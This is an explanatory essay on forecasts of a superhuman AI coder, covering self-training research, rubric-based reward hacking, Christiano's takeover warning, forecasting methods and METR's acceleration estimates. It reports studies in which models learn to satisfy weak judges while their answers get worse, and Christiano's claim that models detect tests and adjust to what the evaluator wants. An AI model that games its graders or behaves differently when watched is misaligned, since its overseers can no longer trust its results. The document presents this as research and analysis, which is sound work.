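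In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found that both sides could be right. They trained tiny models on made-up arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length never extended what the models could do on them. But when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could sometimes solve, the share of longer problems they solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by up to 42%.

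All of these models are far smaller than those of the leading companies, so the results can't show how much the loop could improve a model at OpenBrain's scale. They suggest that the choice of problems matters a lot, and that the best ones are those the model rarely solves, which also need the most accurate checker.

### Which kinds of self-training are IDA

In self-distillation, a model learns from its own output. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two advantages a model can have as its own teacher: extra information or extra computation. Self-distillation can be IDA only if the teacher has extra computation.

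*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) comes closest to the scenario. A model writes many solutions to each question, checks them in several stages and trains on those it accepts, without reference answers or an outside teacher. This improved Qwen3 models in math, science and coding. The method is a round of IDA in which the model checks its own work, so training can reinforce mistakes the model regularly misses.

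Other methods use extra information. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one copy of the model sees the correct solution and trains another copy that sees only the problem. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) does something similar with written feedback on the model's attempt. These methods resemble IDA, but someone has to provide the solution or the feedback, so they can't by themselves teach a model more than its teachers know.

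Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, trained each of six models on code it had written, without checking any of the code, and all six got better at programming. Apple's method is useful, but it isn't IDA because there is no amplified system for the model to imitate.

### Judging work that has no test

AI 2027 assumes that by early 2027 models will judge subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, well enough for IDA to improve them at many tasks. Developers already use models as judges in training. The judge often has a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the reward depends on how many of them the answer meets.

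The main danger is that the model learns to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the model's newly credited criteria three leading models all rejected.

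| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The worked example assumed that the checker's error rate stays fixed. With the weak judge, the error rate rose during training, because answers that a judge wrongly rates as good earn the same reward as good ones and so become more common. The weak judge's scores kept rising almost to the end, but the model's score on a separate medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

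A better judge solved only part of the problem. Even after training with the strong judge, leading models judged the trained model's answers better than the original model's only when they graded with the rubric, and worse when they graded without it. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so the answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that rewards rose without a matching rise in quality as judged by a stronger model, and proposed a one-line change to the reward to reduce the problem.

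These results make IDA more plausible for coding, where tests catch many mistakes, than for work such as choosing experiments. AI 2027 has a similar split, since Agent-3 is a superhuman coder but still weak in research taste.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, eight years after he proposed a way to avoid training on flawed measures of success. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them.

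He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator appears to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, better test results may not mean that a model behaves better when no one is checking.

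The rubric experiments support what Christiano says about gaming, but not a takeover or a date, which are his judgment. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview a few days later, he said that fixing flawed rewards and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hoped AI systems would find a solution while speeding up AI research.

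## The forecast date and how it has moved

The March 2027 date is based on *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement to the scenario. Lifland, Jurkovic and forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder for its own use. One of their two methods extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other estimates how long AI would take to progress from a hard benchmark to real work.

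### Extending the trend in task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to how long the task took people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

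Lifland and Jurkovic used the stricter 80% horizon, which was 15 minutes for the best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, between the long-run figure and the 3.5 months that METR found for 2024 onward. They disagreed about how long the horizon had to be for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median estimate was 1.5 work-months, or 250 hours. Lifland's was 10 work-years, to allow for differences between METR's tasks and real work.

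Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours takes about 10 doublings, or 45 months at a constant 4.5 months each. But both forecasters gave at least a 40% probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months, so 10 doublings take about 29 months.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
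|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (250 hours) | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 work-years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

These dates leave out two small adjustments. Making the system fast and cheap enough adds about four months, and the date moves about one month earlier because companies have better models than they have released. More importantly, the dates leave out how much AI itself speeds up research. With everything included, the median date in the simulations was 2027 for both forecasters.

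### Adding up the gaps

The second method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making a piece of code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic counted it as saturated once a model beat about 95% of human attempts. A curve fitted to past record scores reaches that level sometime in 2026. They then listed what such a model would still lack. The table gives their median estimates of how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

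| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
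| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. The simulations then gave shorter times because they included AI speeding up research along the way.

FutureSearch's forecasters expected a longer wait, and its Dan Schwarz explained why. They disagreed most with the others about work without tests. Schwarz argued that if a software task takes a person six months, a company can hardly develop an AI for it in much less time, since people would need about that long to produce examples or check the results. The same difficulty limits iterated distillation and amplification, which needs a reliable checker. FutureSearch also expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while the others relied on an estimate of fiftyfold, and thought that teams of agents would have trouble dividing up work.

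The April 2025 median forecasts for a superhuman coder, adjusted for factors outside the models such as geopolitics, were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique. It mainly criticized the faster curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Since the first doubling takes 4.5 months, any number of doublings takes no more than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Even a curve that started at a nanosecond would reach a trillion years by that date. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

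The 10% figure had no range of uncertainty in the original model, although few other parts of the model mattered more. The authors argued that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week, because it takes fewer new skills. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, or about half. titotal doubted the premise, arguing that a beginner can often get through a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's project takes experience, and that AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

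Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But he thought some acceleration was plausible, especially for very long tasks, because going from 100 years to 1,000 should be much easier than going from one day to ten. The authors have since added that an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend has to shoot up eventually. Lifland also defended using intuition where there was no data. He said that without built-in acceleration, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 became much less likely, though still more than 10% likely.

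Lifland conceded several smaller points, including that one of the arguments for acceleration did not hold up and that a graph the authors had promoted didn't show a typical run of their model. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, which moved his medians to 2029 with the first method and 2030 with the second.

The authors later disclosed a coding error in how the model calculated AI's growing speed-up of research, called the progress multiplier. Suppose the multiplier rises from 1.1 today to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The authors had meant the part above 1 to grow at a steady percentage rate, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code instead applied steady growth to the whole multiplier, which gives 3.06. The error made the model's median arrival date for a superhuman coder about nine months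 too early.

titotal's doubts about the shape of the curve have held up fairly well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For these AIs, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes, each doubling in length added about as much difficulty as the last. The data so far don't show doublings getting easier as tasks get longer, but they include nothing close to a year-long project.

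### Later, then earlier again

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced both methods with a single model. Its median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2027 to 2028 under the old methods. Most of the shift of three to five years came from better modeling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and a smaller part came from new evidence about AI.

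The authors also switched to a weaker milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Unlike the superhuman coder, it does not have to be 30 times faster than the best engineer. The medians below are therefore not directly comparable with those from April 2025. The last row is for a more demanding milestone.

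| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the 23 months from the scenario's publication to March 2027 would take 35 months, and the superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028.

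The individual measures behind the average differ widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the faulty graph.

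The AI Futures Project's April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut, from three years to one, the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, also from April, made a smaller change, moving its median for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031, and its forecaster still thought March 2027 unlikely.

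By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the speed multiplier minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the multiplier minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

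The starting value is very uncertain. A METR experiment found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 times. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff was weak evidence, partly because it was small and people judge their own speed-up badly.

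The August update also raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace the scenario predicted. If that pace held, the events forecast for March 2027 would happen between June 2027 and January 2028. Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest revision came three months later, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were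 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. From METR's figures they derived a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, or about 80% of a doubling on a proportional scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). They calculated that this was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

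All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Such a system would also have to do the coding, so the new forecast implies that coding will be fully automated in 2027 too, though not necessarily by March.

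Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also filtered the thousands of possible futures in their existing model, keeping only those with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, a month before the scenario reaches even the lesser milestone of a superhuman coder. This result deserves less weight than the others because it comes from extreme cases of a model whose prediction for the present had just proved wrong.

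The lead over the scenario may also be smaller than five months. METR's figure covers all progress, while the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubles the overall rate of progress, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, so by this comparison Anthropic is at most about two months ahead. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, estimates that such a speed-up would require researchers to work about ten times as fast, because they still have to wait for experiments.

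### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that its release could help competitors. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can mainly examine one index, which combines Anthropic's models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

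Anthropic's own estimates provide some support. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its rate of progress. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used one indicator in the private version of the same report to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

A one-off jump could explain part of the rise. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, in 2026, and the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump with no lasting change of pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule out that explanation. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well.

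The share due to AI is also in dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would also have bought more chips for experiments, because faster researchers can use more of them. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, and allowing for the extra chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Shares here are measured on a proportional scale, so half of a doubling is a factor of about 1.4. AI would still be the reason for buying the chips, but a company can't keep increasing its chip supply as quickly as it can copy software.

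If METR is right, AI has already sped up progress to about the point where Newman expected bottlenecks to start limiting it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that this rules out the strongest claims about a shortage of compute for experiments, but that the shortage could still slow progress later.

### Week-long tasks and judgment

METR's measurements of public models are easier to check, but they became less precise in 2026 as its tasks became too easy for the models. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

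In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results from a new METR suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is faster than the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed.

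Even so, extending the trend at this rate gives a horizon of only two or three work weeks in March 2027. At 50% reliability, the level used for METR's headline figures, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's requirement of 250 hours around the summer of 2027. At 80% reliability, it would get there later. Errors in timing the human workers probably wouldn't change these estimates much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that such errors could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of growth at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

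The larger problem is that METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The new suite also included some tasks that require judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so this is stronger evidence against a superhuman AI researcher in early 2027 than against a superhuman coder.

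OpenAI has acknowledged the same gap in its own data, according to Faisal. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work. The gap also matters for a superhuman coder, because coding in AI research includes projects with vague instructions and no tests. FutureSearch expected handling such projects to be the step that would take longest.
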